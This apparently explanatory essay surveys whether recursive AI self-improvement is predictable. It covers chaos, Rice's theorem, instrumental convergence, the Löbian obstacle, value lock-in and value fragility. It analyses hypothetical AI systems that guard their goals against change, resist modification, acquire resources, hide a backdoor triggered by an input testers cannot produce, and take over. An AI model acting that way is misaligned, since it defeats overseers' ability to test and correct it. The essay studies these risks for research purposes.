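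Such control works only if corrections arrive faster than the errors grow and act on whatever is causing the errors, according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023). Complete control of a human brain might require precise microscopic inputs at points inside it, more than once a second. Steering a company or a government requires much looser control, and an AI system could do it without predicting anybody's exact thoughts.

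When somebody controls a chaotic system, a forecaster needs to know the controller's aim. For example, a run that somebody holds at 0.75 is easy to predict for anyone who knows that 0.75 is the target. If later AI systems can steer events around the chaotic parts of the world, the long-run outcome will depend less on accidents and more on the goals of those systems. Chaos could still matter earlier, if small events determine which system gains that control and what goals it has.

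### When the statistics fail too

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaotic system in which even the averages are unpredictable. A multistable system has several basins of attraction, each with its own averages, so a forecaster who can't tell which basin contains the starting point doesn't know which averages apply. In a non-stationary system, the averages change unpredictably over time. AI Impacts finds that chaos in humans, from single neurons upwards, is often both multistable and non-stationary.

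A system can also become chaotic when its conditions change. *Chaos in Humans* describes experiments in which researchers flashed light at a retina. Below 9 flashes a second, the neurons responded to each flash in the same way. Above 9, only every second response was the same, and above 12, only every fourth. Above 15, the responses were chaotic. The logistic map behaves similarly when its factor of 4 is changed. With a factor of 2, every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to 0.5, and with 3.2, almost every run settles into alternating between two values.

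It is unclear which of these descriptions fits a self-improving AI. Just Josh's *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, a post on a personal blog, argues that this disagreement lies behind many disputes about AI safety. On one view, the long-term future is like a chaotic system, and tiny differences in what people do during a short period now will decide everything that follows. On the other, it is like a gas whose individual collisions average out, so only large trends matter. Just Josh puts about 10% on the first view and 90% on the second, but says the field needs better ways to find out which is right.

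The comparison with climate is limited because climate statistics come from long records of an atmosphere whose physics stays the same. Recursive self-improvement has no such record, and each round changes the system that carries out the next one, much as changing the flash rate altered the retina's behaviour. The process is therefore likely to be non-stationary, at least while the designs are changing quickly. Forecasts based on fixed constraints, such as the speed of light and the energy available from a given amount of fuel, could still remain valid for many rounds. Reliable odds would also be less useful here than in meteorology, since there may be only one run and so no later ones to make up for a bad outcome.

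### The nearest measurements

Nobody appears to have measured a Lyapunov exponent for a self-improving AI. Doing so would require several runs that start from almost the same state and continue for many rounds. Nobody has measured Burtsev's ratio R, which determines whether a small lead in capability grows or shrinks. In his model, a process that has just crossed the threshold amplifies leads so slowly that it could look like ordinary acceleration.

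*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured how small differences develop within a single training run, which is one step of a round. The researchers trained a neural network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight near the start of training reliably led the copy to a different solution, but the same change later did not. The distance between the two networks didn't grow exponentially, so a single Lyapunov exponent would describe it poorly. The networks also reached similar levels of performance, so a forecast of accuracy would have held even though a forecast of the weights failed.

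Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks that started from random weights. But more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable, so small differences don't necessarily matter less as training continues.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, come closer to measuring a Lyapunov exponent, although they study discussion between models. Committees of five language-model agents discussed twelve policy scenarios for 20 rounds each and chose among three options. The researchers removed all randomness, so repeated runs were identical, and then changed the wording or formatting of the scenario but not its meaning. The discussions diverged in almost every scenario, and the final recommendation often changed.

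Shimao and colleagues also ran committees of agents on commercial models and compared repeated runs with identical instructions. In one scenario, the differences between runs grew at a rate of 0.022 to 0.095 per round, depending on the makeup of the committee. At those rates, a difference doubles every 7 to 31 rounds, whereas in the logistic map it doubles every step. Shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments reduced the rate in all four scenarios where they tried it. The researchers do not claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense, and their agents did not modify themselves or build successors.

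It may not be possible to define a single exponent for such systems. Lyapunov exponents describe how extremely small differences grow or shrink, but *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that a committee's state also changes in jumps, as when a model picks the highest-scoring word and every other agent then reads it. A small difference may have no effect on the discussion until it changes one of these choices. A laboratory's decision to train one design rather than another is the same kind of jump.

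### Predicting a smarter system

Chaos limits forecasters who don't know the starting state exactly. Other limits would apply even to someone with a perfect copy of the system's code. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
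2. The person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The second step is the weak one, because a person with a copy of the system could run it on a fast computer and read off its decisions without being any smarter than before. Yampolskiy could answer that the copy is then doing the predicting. The proof would then hold, but its conclusion would be less interesting because it would cover only people without such help. The proof also rules out only accurate prediction of every decision. Someone may still be able to predict many of a superintelligence's decisions, such as the obvious ones. Yampolskiy acknowledges that statistical predictions can still be better than random.

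Chess shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the moves leading to it are not. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make. If they had, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew its moves would be aimed at winning, and it won. Under the standard chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above about 99%. A wider gap makes the stronger player's moves harder for the weaker player to predict, but makes the result easier for anyone to predict.

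The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that as a system becomes more intelligent, people should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. He calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, though he rejects Vinge's conclusion that superintelligence would make the future unknowable.

The chess forecast depends on conditions that may not hold in recursive self-improvement. IBM built Deep Blue to win, and the rules of chess define winning, so everybody knew its goal. Anyone who was wrong about the goal would have been confidently wrong about the result. The forecast also depends on one side being much stronger. If several AI systems of similar ability compete, their ability doesn't indicate which will win.

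AI systems would face the same problem in every round of self-improvement. A system that designs a smarter successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Yampolskiy calls this Vinge's Principle. The system would have to judge the design by its general properties, as people would.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

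No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "yes", because such a procedure could also tell whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a second program that runs P silently and prints "yes" if P finishes. Checking whether the second program ever prints "yes" would then show whether P stops.

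The theorem seems to rule out a test for whether an AI system will ever do something harmful, and it does rule out one that always gives a correct answer for every possible program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has a particular property, and programmers can make this easier by writing programs in restricted forms. A checker can also be completely reliable if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Nor does the theorem apply to questions with a time limit, such as whether a program prints "yes" within its first million steps, because one can run it and see. (Running a program can't in general establish that it will never do something, since it might do it later.)

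A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every possible state. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, which is too many to examine in practice.

A self-improving system could therefore adopt only successors that it can prove have some desired property. It would have to reject designs that have the property if it couldn't find a proof, which might slow its progress. Stating the property is a larger difficulty, because "does not harm people" is much harder to express mathematically than "never prints yes".

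### Irreducible processes seen from a distance

Rice's theorem limits what any one procedure can decide about all programs, but predicting even a single program can take a lot of computation. Some programs are what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, which means there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step.

A process can be chaotic without being irreducible. The logistic map with r = 4 is chaotic, but if it starts at sin²(πa), its value after n steps is sin²(2^n πa), which can be calculated without going through the steps in between. An irreducible process has no such formula, even for someone who knows the starting state perfectly. If AI research is irreducible, the only way to find out exactly what the tenth system will be like is to go through all ten rounds of self-improvement or simulate them in full.

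Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. A simple one is a row of black and white cells, each of which changes colour according to a fixed rule based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Some of these rules produce patterns with no apparent shortcut for predicting them. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried to predict such patterns at a coarser level. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a simpler rule that would produce the same large-scale pattern. They found one for many irreducible automata. Yampolskiy quotes their finding that irreducible processes can be predictable, and even reducible, at this coarser level.

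Israeli and Goldenfeld's result is the best formal support for high-level forecasts, because it shows that a process's broad features can be predictable without simulating every step even when its details are not. But they were free to choose any coarse description that worked. A forecaster of recursive self-improvement has to predict particular features, such as who ends up in control, which a workable description may leave out. Growth models, for example, leave out the systems' goals.

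### Bostrom's three routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes three ways that less intelligent observers could predict what a superintelligence would do. One uses its design: if its makers succeed in giving it a particular goal, and it keeps that goal, observers can predict that it will pursue the goal. As in chess, the prediction becomes more reliable as the system becomes more capable. In recursive self-improvement, however, the original makers design only the first system, so the prediction holds only if every later designer preserves the goal.

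Another way to predict an AI's motives is through inheritance. A digital mind copied from a human brain may keep that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. According to AI Impacts, parts of the brain are chaotic, so even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original's neural activity within about a second. A forecaster could therefore hope to predict the copy's general character, but not its particular thoughts. It is less clear which motives a system inherits if it is not a copy of a brain.

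The last route to a prediction relies on means that are useful for many different goals. For example, more resources make almost any goal easier to achieve, so one can expect a superintelligence to acquire them even if its final goal is unknown. This is called instrumental convergence. This route requires less information about the first system than the others do, because it doesn't depend on a goal surviving from one round of self-improvement to the next.

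Bostrom made similar predictions in an earlier comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to expand into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that each set of values its creators might plausibly hold defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is good according to those values. He thought the world would probably settle into one of these attractors. The expansion would look much the same from outside in each case, but one would have to know the system's values to predict what it would do with the matter it reached.

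## Arguments about whether goals survive redesign and become permanent

The main reason to expect later systems to keep the goals of earlier ones is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means serve almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's list of these means includes acquiring resources, staying in existence, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and keeping one's goals unchanged. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if it had a different one.

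### Gallow's test of instrumental convergence

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to test how much of this list is right. He objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A forecaster needs to know what an AI system will do, so Gallow tests only the claim about what agents will do.

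Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are unknown. Each possible outcome has a number that measures how well it would satisfy Sia. Gallow draws these numbers at random, with the same average for every outcome, and asks which options Sia is more likely to choose. In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to choose either, whatever they are. For example, it is as likely to leave resources alone as to acquire them.

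Some tendencies appear when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. Changing them leads only to *a* with the new desires, while keeping them lets Sia pick the better of *a* and *b* with the old desires. If the values Sia assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so Sia keeps its desires in two cases out of three. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions, and he considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

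For much the same reason, Sia tends to choose options that leave it more choices later. It is also somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to many outcomes usually has an expected value close to the average, so it is less often the best option.

Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Sia would find it hard to predict the results of improving its own mind, which if anything makes it less likely to do so. A preference for more choices can also conflict with survival. If the safe option ends the game, but surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, Sia is more likely to play the round.

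These tendencies are weak, because an option can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. An agent also sometimes does best by changing its goal. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button as often as possible, when pressing the button changes that goal. The test also assumes random desires, whereas training pushes a system towards particular ones. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but says it is fair to worry that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else.

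Sia judges every option by its present desires, but not every system would. In 2016 Tom Everitt and three colleagues examined when an agent would choose to change its own utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve its goal. An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. An agent that overlooks how changing itself would affect its later actions has no reason to avoid such changes. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees these effects and scores them by its present utility function. So a forecaster needs to know how a system evaluates the future before assuming that it will protect its goal.

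### Proving that a successor is safe

A system with a strong reason to keep its goal can still lose it, because the system may be unable to tell whether a successor shares that goal. If each round of redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the goal, independently of the other rounds, the goal would have a 90% chance of surviving ten rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. To keep its goal over many rounds, a system would need an extremely reliable way to check its successors.

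Mathematical proof seems the most reliable check available. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff investigated whether a chain of systems could use it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announces their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct way to build such a chain fails at the last of these steps:

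1. A system takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.
3. The successor will be smarter, so the system can't predict its actions and check them one by one.
4. The system can prove that the successor will act only when it has found a proof of safety.
5. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the system must also prove that whatever its axioms prove is true.

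Löb's theorem blocks step 5, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that the theorem covers logical systems at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can already prove X. The system can therefore complete step 5 for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe, and step 3 rules out checking every action in advance. It also can't complete step 5 for all statements at once, because those include 0 = 1, and a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then it is true" could also prove that 0 = 1.

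The obstacle would remain even if the successor were no smarter. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a machine considering whether to rewrite itself can't affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It therefore couldn't guarantee in general that even an exact copy of itself would reason soundly.

A system can trust a successor with weaker axioms if it has an extra axiom stating that the weaker ones prove only truths. The successor lacks that extra axiom, so it can trust only a successor with still weaker axioms. A system that starts with ten such extra axioms, each covering all the axioms below it, has none left after ten successors.

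### Partial ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, both produce an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper also considers barring a machine from rewriting certain parts of its own code, but the machine could then never improve those parts.

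The problem also affects knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form certain sentences about their own reasoning. Most models of rational agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid the inconsistency.

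Another option is to settle for high confidence instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results of this kind. Its agents use updateless decision theory, meaning they do what they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face.

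Demski and colleagues consider an agent that decides at the outset what it will do in every possible situation. They assume that its success depends only on what it does, not on how it is built. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never gains by modifying itself. They find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent could work out all its decisions in advance. An agent that could do so would also never have to trust a later version whose decisions it couldn't predict, whereas a self-improving system has to.

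An agent that decides about one situation at a time is more realistic, but it may have a reason to change itself. In one example, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It receives $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its other choice is green, red has the higher expected payoff. It may end up with $5, whereas an agent that planned both choices together would get $10. Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable, then look for more realistic assumptions.

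Even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would not guarantee much about the real world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a proof about the environment must start from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. AI laboratories now judge new models by testing them, and no one has proved that a large language model is safe. The obstacle is therefore a poor argument that goals will drift, but it matters because it rules out the simplest way to be certain that they won't.

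In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that the problem of keeping goals stable under self-modification has any general and realistic solution. He expects attempts to make part of a system unchangeable to fail, because the rest of the system could work around that part or persuade someone to alter it. Instead, he would give systems metagoals, which are goals about how their other goals may change. Some metagoals are meant to keep goals fixed, and others to let them change only slowly.

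Several of Goertzel's proposals rely on the contraction mapping theorem. If each round of a process shrinks the distance between any two possible states by at least a fixed proportion, then repeated rounds lead to a single state that no longer changes. For example, repeatedly moving a number halfway to 50 brings it ever closer to 50, whatever the starting number. Goertzel applies the theorem to probability distributions over a system's states, but only sketches his proofs. A process that met the theorem's conditions would lead to stable goals, but they would be the same whatever the starting goals were. Designers who wanted to preserve a particular goal would have to ensure that the process settled on it.

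### Goals whose terms lose their meaning

A goal can also change when the system discovers that the world is not as it thought. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent's goal is stated in terms of its model of the world, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that model.

Suppose a system's goal is to keep every person alive, and it learns how to copy people's brains into computers. The goal doesn't specify whether deleting one of two identical copies counts as a death. Its wording hasn't changed, but the system has to decide how to apply it, and different decisions could lead to very different futures. A forecaster can't list these decisions in advance, since they depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Self-improvement makes such decisions more likely to arise, because better systems should make more discoveries.

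### The case for permanence

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that goals could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if people built institutions to preserve them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who wrote it, assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

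Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the long-run future locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has seen millions of similar civilisations, so an outcome can be locked in before anyone alive knows what it will be. Sienicki and Sienicki instead ask whether people still have a realistic means of regaining their influence. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, an outcome can be locked in even if the people in power could change it, provided that they almost certainly won't.

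The first part of the argument is that computers can store complicated values without loss. The Bible's writers did not record enough of their views for anyone today to learn what they would think of a new technology. A stored AI system, or a digital copy of a human brain, could answer questions about its values at any later time.

Storing several copies protects information from random errors. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The same method works for computation if several machines perform each part of a calculation and pass on the most common result. To keep the overall error rate constant over w operations, the hardware per operation only has to grow in proportion to log w, so the total number of operations is proportional to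 w log w. A calculation of 10^24 steps is a trillion times as long as one of 10^12 steps, but it needs only twice as much hardware per operation.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent. But a meteorite that hit a computer would damage all the copies on it, so an institution would also have to keep copies in many places. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could also defend itself against rebellions, since it could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which might be stronger.

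### Why exact copies can still drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a program can change its goals as a result of running correctly. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its methods, and each adjustment changes its stored data. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it has learned, as human values seem to be, some of those changes may alter its goals. Comparing copies of the system would not reveal this if they had all learned the same things and changed in the same way.

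Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping earlier versions of the system as judges. For a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask what to do. It could also give several copies the same facts and arguments in different orders. If their answers depended on the order, or if the original strongly rejected what a more experienced version proposed, the goals might have drifted. A majority vote among many systems with slightly different histories would remove random drift.

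The original would still have to learn enough about a changed world to judge it, and that learning could change its goals too. An institution that feared this could keep its systems away from disturbing arguments, stop all philosophical inquiry, or, at the extreme, halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could in practice eliminate every internal source of drift it wanted to, though they concede that they can't identify and exclude all possible sources. They are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because complete stagnation would be enough.

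The checks work less well when systems keep improving, as they would under recursive self-improvement. Testers who are at least as capable as the system they test can notice any flaw that would let the system recognize the test. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could always keep this advantage if it never improved its AI. Otherwise, it would have to improve its systems in small steps and use many testers for each new one.

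Some inputs would be impossible to test. For example, a system might behave well except when someone shows it the two prime factors of a certain huge number. Testers who can't factor the number can't produce this input, but the system could recognise it by multiplying the factors. Finnveden and colleagues would deal with such cases by supervising the system or inspecting its internal computations. Their argument for permanence is therefore stronger for goals that are fixed after self-improvement has stopped than for goals that have to survive it.

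Formation Research, which studies the risks of lock-in, agrees with the argument about error correction and says that nobody has worked on it explicitly since *AGI and Lock-in*. The group proposes ways to break an undesirable lock-in, such as adding random errors to the controlling system or restarting it at regular intervals. Finnveden and colleagues would use restarts to keep an institution loyal to its goals, whereas Formation Research hopes that restarts would interrupt the system's control long enough for others to intervene.

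### MacAskill's case that permanence is likely

MacAskill goes further than Finnveden and colleagues, arguing that lasting effects are fairly likely to begin this century. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he lists what has kept societies changing and explains how advanced AI could remove those causes.

| What has caused change so far | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds that do not age, or much longer human lives |
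| New generations have different values | The ability to choose the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of children |
| People change their minds | Self-modification that makes a belief or preference unshakeable |
| Institutions depart from their founders' aims | AI systems that enforce a constitution, with the original version stored as a check |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Technological maturity, when society has discovered nearly everything it can |
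| Rivals compete and invade | One dominant power, or technology that makes territory much easier to defend than to attack |

In one thought experiment, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime could have lasted indefinitely. A later dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to support it. Space settlement could have a similar effect without a dictator if star systems are easy to defend, because whoever claims them first could keep them.

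None of this has to be in place at the start. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how fast the risk falls. If the government has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, its chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and that chance approaches zero as more stages follow. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%.

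MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Suppose this value depended on three independent, equally important coin tosses, one of them made before 2100. After that toss, the variance would be a third lower, but the typical error of a forecast, which is the square root of the variance, would be only about 18% lower. This would help forecasters in 2100 but would not make the toss easier to predict today.

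The estimate is MacAskill's own judgement and does not come from a model. He attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he says he isn't very confident these events will happen. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

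### The wash-out objection

MacAskill wrote the paper in reply to the common objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. History seems to support this, because civilisation has always been changing and almost nothing has had lasting effects. People who make the objection often allow one exception, human extinction, because it is permanent.

MacAskill answers that past change does not guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in a slot. The comparison assumes that the wheel is slowing down, which critics doubt. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) discusses an earlier version of the argument, in which MacAskill compared society to molten glass that may soon cool and set. It calls three of his claims contentious: that society is now easy to shape, that people can shape its future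 values, and that society starts out flexible and later becomes rigid.

He also questions whether extinction is an exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling this part of the cosmos. On these figures, extinction would leave the region empty in no more than about a quarter of cases, and in the rest it would determine who lives there.

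An AI takeover would probably leave behind a civilisation run by AI systems. Anyone who regards a takeover as a permanent loss already accepts that who gains control now can matter in the distant future. This is an effective reply to people who worry about AI takeover but expect the effects of everything else to fade. It doesn't refute someone who thinks the effects of a takeover would fade too.

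### Hanson's doubts and the role of competition

The economist Robin Hanson raised more specific doubts in "MacAskill on Value Lock-In", a 2022 review of MacAskill's book on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that living forever does not keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software also "rots", in that programs often stop working when the hardware and other software around them change, even though every bit of the program is intact. He also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that learning does not change.

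These examples show that durability is not enough, which Finnveden and colleagues accept. But none of the organisations on Hanson's list could restart its founders and ask them to judge its present leaders. Hanson's point about software is harder to answer, because an institution would have to control its surroundings as well as its code, which is easiest in a world that has stopped changing.

Hanson points out that values could stop changing in two ways. One power with stable values could take over the world, or competition without any central power could make the fittest values the most common. MacAskill's most dramatic predictions rely on a takeover. Hanson finds only one takeover scenario remotely adequate, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical that this will happen. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a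 small lead into a decisive one. This part of their disagreement is about growth, and the growth models do not settle it. Hanson adds that any power that did take over would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely threat to a lock-in. However, a goal that lasted for a billion years would still be permanent for most purposes.

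Without a takeover, whether goals become permanent depends largely on whether competition continues. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, considers military competition between societies the source of change most likely to survive advanced technology. That competition might end if one country gained a large enough lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend.

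Continued competition could also have a predictable result. Karnofsky suggests that the most productive, ambitious and aggressive digital beings might come to fill most of the galaxy, whatever anyone had planned. The first systems' starting goals would then be of little use for forecasting the outcome, because competition would have replaced any goals that put their holders at a disadvantage.

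## Arguments about whether small differences in starting goals grow or shrink

Even if later systems keep the goals of the first ones, those goals may differ slightly from what people intended. How much a slight difference matters depends partly on how value rises with spending. Suppose two optimisers each have a budget of 100 to divide between goods X and Y. One gives X a weight of 51 and Y a weight of 49, and the other does the reverse. If value is linear in each good, so that every unit adds the same value, the first optimiser buys only X and the second buys only Y. If value is logarithmic, so that each doubling of a good adds the same value, the first spends 51 on X and the second spends 49, so they divide their budgets almost identically.

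The table also includes cases in between, where an amount x of a good has value x^a. The closer a is to 1, the closer value is to linear.

| Value of an amount x | X-leaning optimiser's spending on X | Y-leaning optimiser's spending on X |
|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 100 | 0 |
| x^0.99 | 98 | 2 |
| x^0.9 | 60 | 40 |
| x^0.5 | 52 | 48 |
| ln x (logarithmic) | 51 | 49 |

An optimiser does best when one more unit of X would add as much value as one more unit of Y. Its ratio of X to Y then equals the ratio of its weights raised to the power 1/(1 − a). This power is 2 when a is 0.5 but 100 when a is 0.99, so the difference in spending becomes large only when returns barely diminish.

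Very different purchases can be similar in value. In the linear case, the X-leaning optimiser would rate a world with only Y at 49/51, or about 96%, of its ideal. But someone who needs some of both goods would find a world with only X or only Y worthless. Predicting what the future will contain is therefore different from predicting how good it will be.

### Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile

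In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) uses "value fragility" for the claim that slightly different values tend to lead to importantly different results under extreme optimisation. Weaker optimisation can keep the results close. If two optimisers with slightly different values each started with 50 of their 100 units of budget on X and could move only one unit, they would spend 51 and 49 on X, even if value rose linearly with spending.

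The best-known argument for fragility is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky doesn't require the future to look human, and if things go well, he expects it to be full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. He worries that a goal system could include nearly everything people value but lack one part, and so produce a worthless future.

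His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Boredom creates diminishing returns by making the hundredth repetition worth less than the first. Without it, every repetition adds the same value, so the mind spends its whole budget on one experience, as the X-leaning optimiser spends everything on X.

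Another such mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. Yudkowsky also imagines one that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, though he is unsure whether this is possible. He thinks more than one of the possible omissions would be ruinous on its own, but not that all of them would be.

One objection is that any successful mind would have boredom because it is useful. Yudkowsky replies that an efficient optimiser needs to explore only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and can then repeat the best option it has found. Humans evolved to desire novelty for its own sake, but other minds need not share that desire. This explains how a mind could lack boredom, but not how likely AI training is to leave out something equally important.

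### A theorem about objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn a version of this worry into mathematics. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume the following:

- More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any attribute in the objective is better for the robot.
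- All attributes draw on shared resources, so the robot eventually has to lower one to raise another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective is at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the resources to raise one that its objective includes.

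Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is about 14.1. In their simulation, the total rises at first, then levels off and falls, so early results would look like success.

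A fall from 20 to 14.1 is a limited loss. The paper's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of value, however low, the possible states above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the person stays above that level. If and only if this condition holds, every incomplete objective eventually leaves the person at or below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

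In the budget example, suppose the person values X plus Y, and the robot maximises X and can sell unlimited amounts of Y to pay for it. Each unit of Y sold buys one unit of X, so the person's total can stay at 100 forever. The condition therefore does not hold, and harm is not guaranteed. But if the person has diminishing returns, extra X makes up for less and less of the lost Y, and the loss grows without limit.

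With diminishing returns, small differences in weights are therefore harmless, but leaving a value out is ruinous. A logarithmic optimiser that gives Y a weight of 1 out of 100 devotes 1 percent of its resources to Y, while one that gives Y no weight devotes nothing to it. The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim about missing values, but it does not cover a system that includes everything people value and gets the weights slightly wrong.

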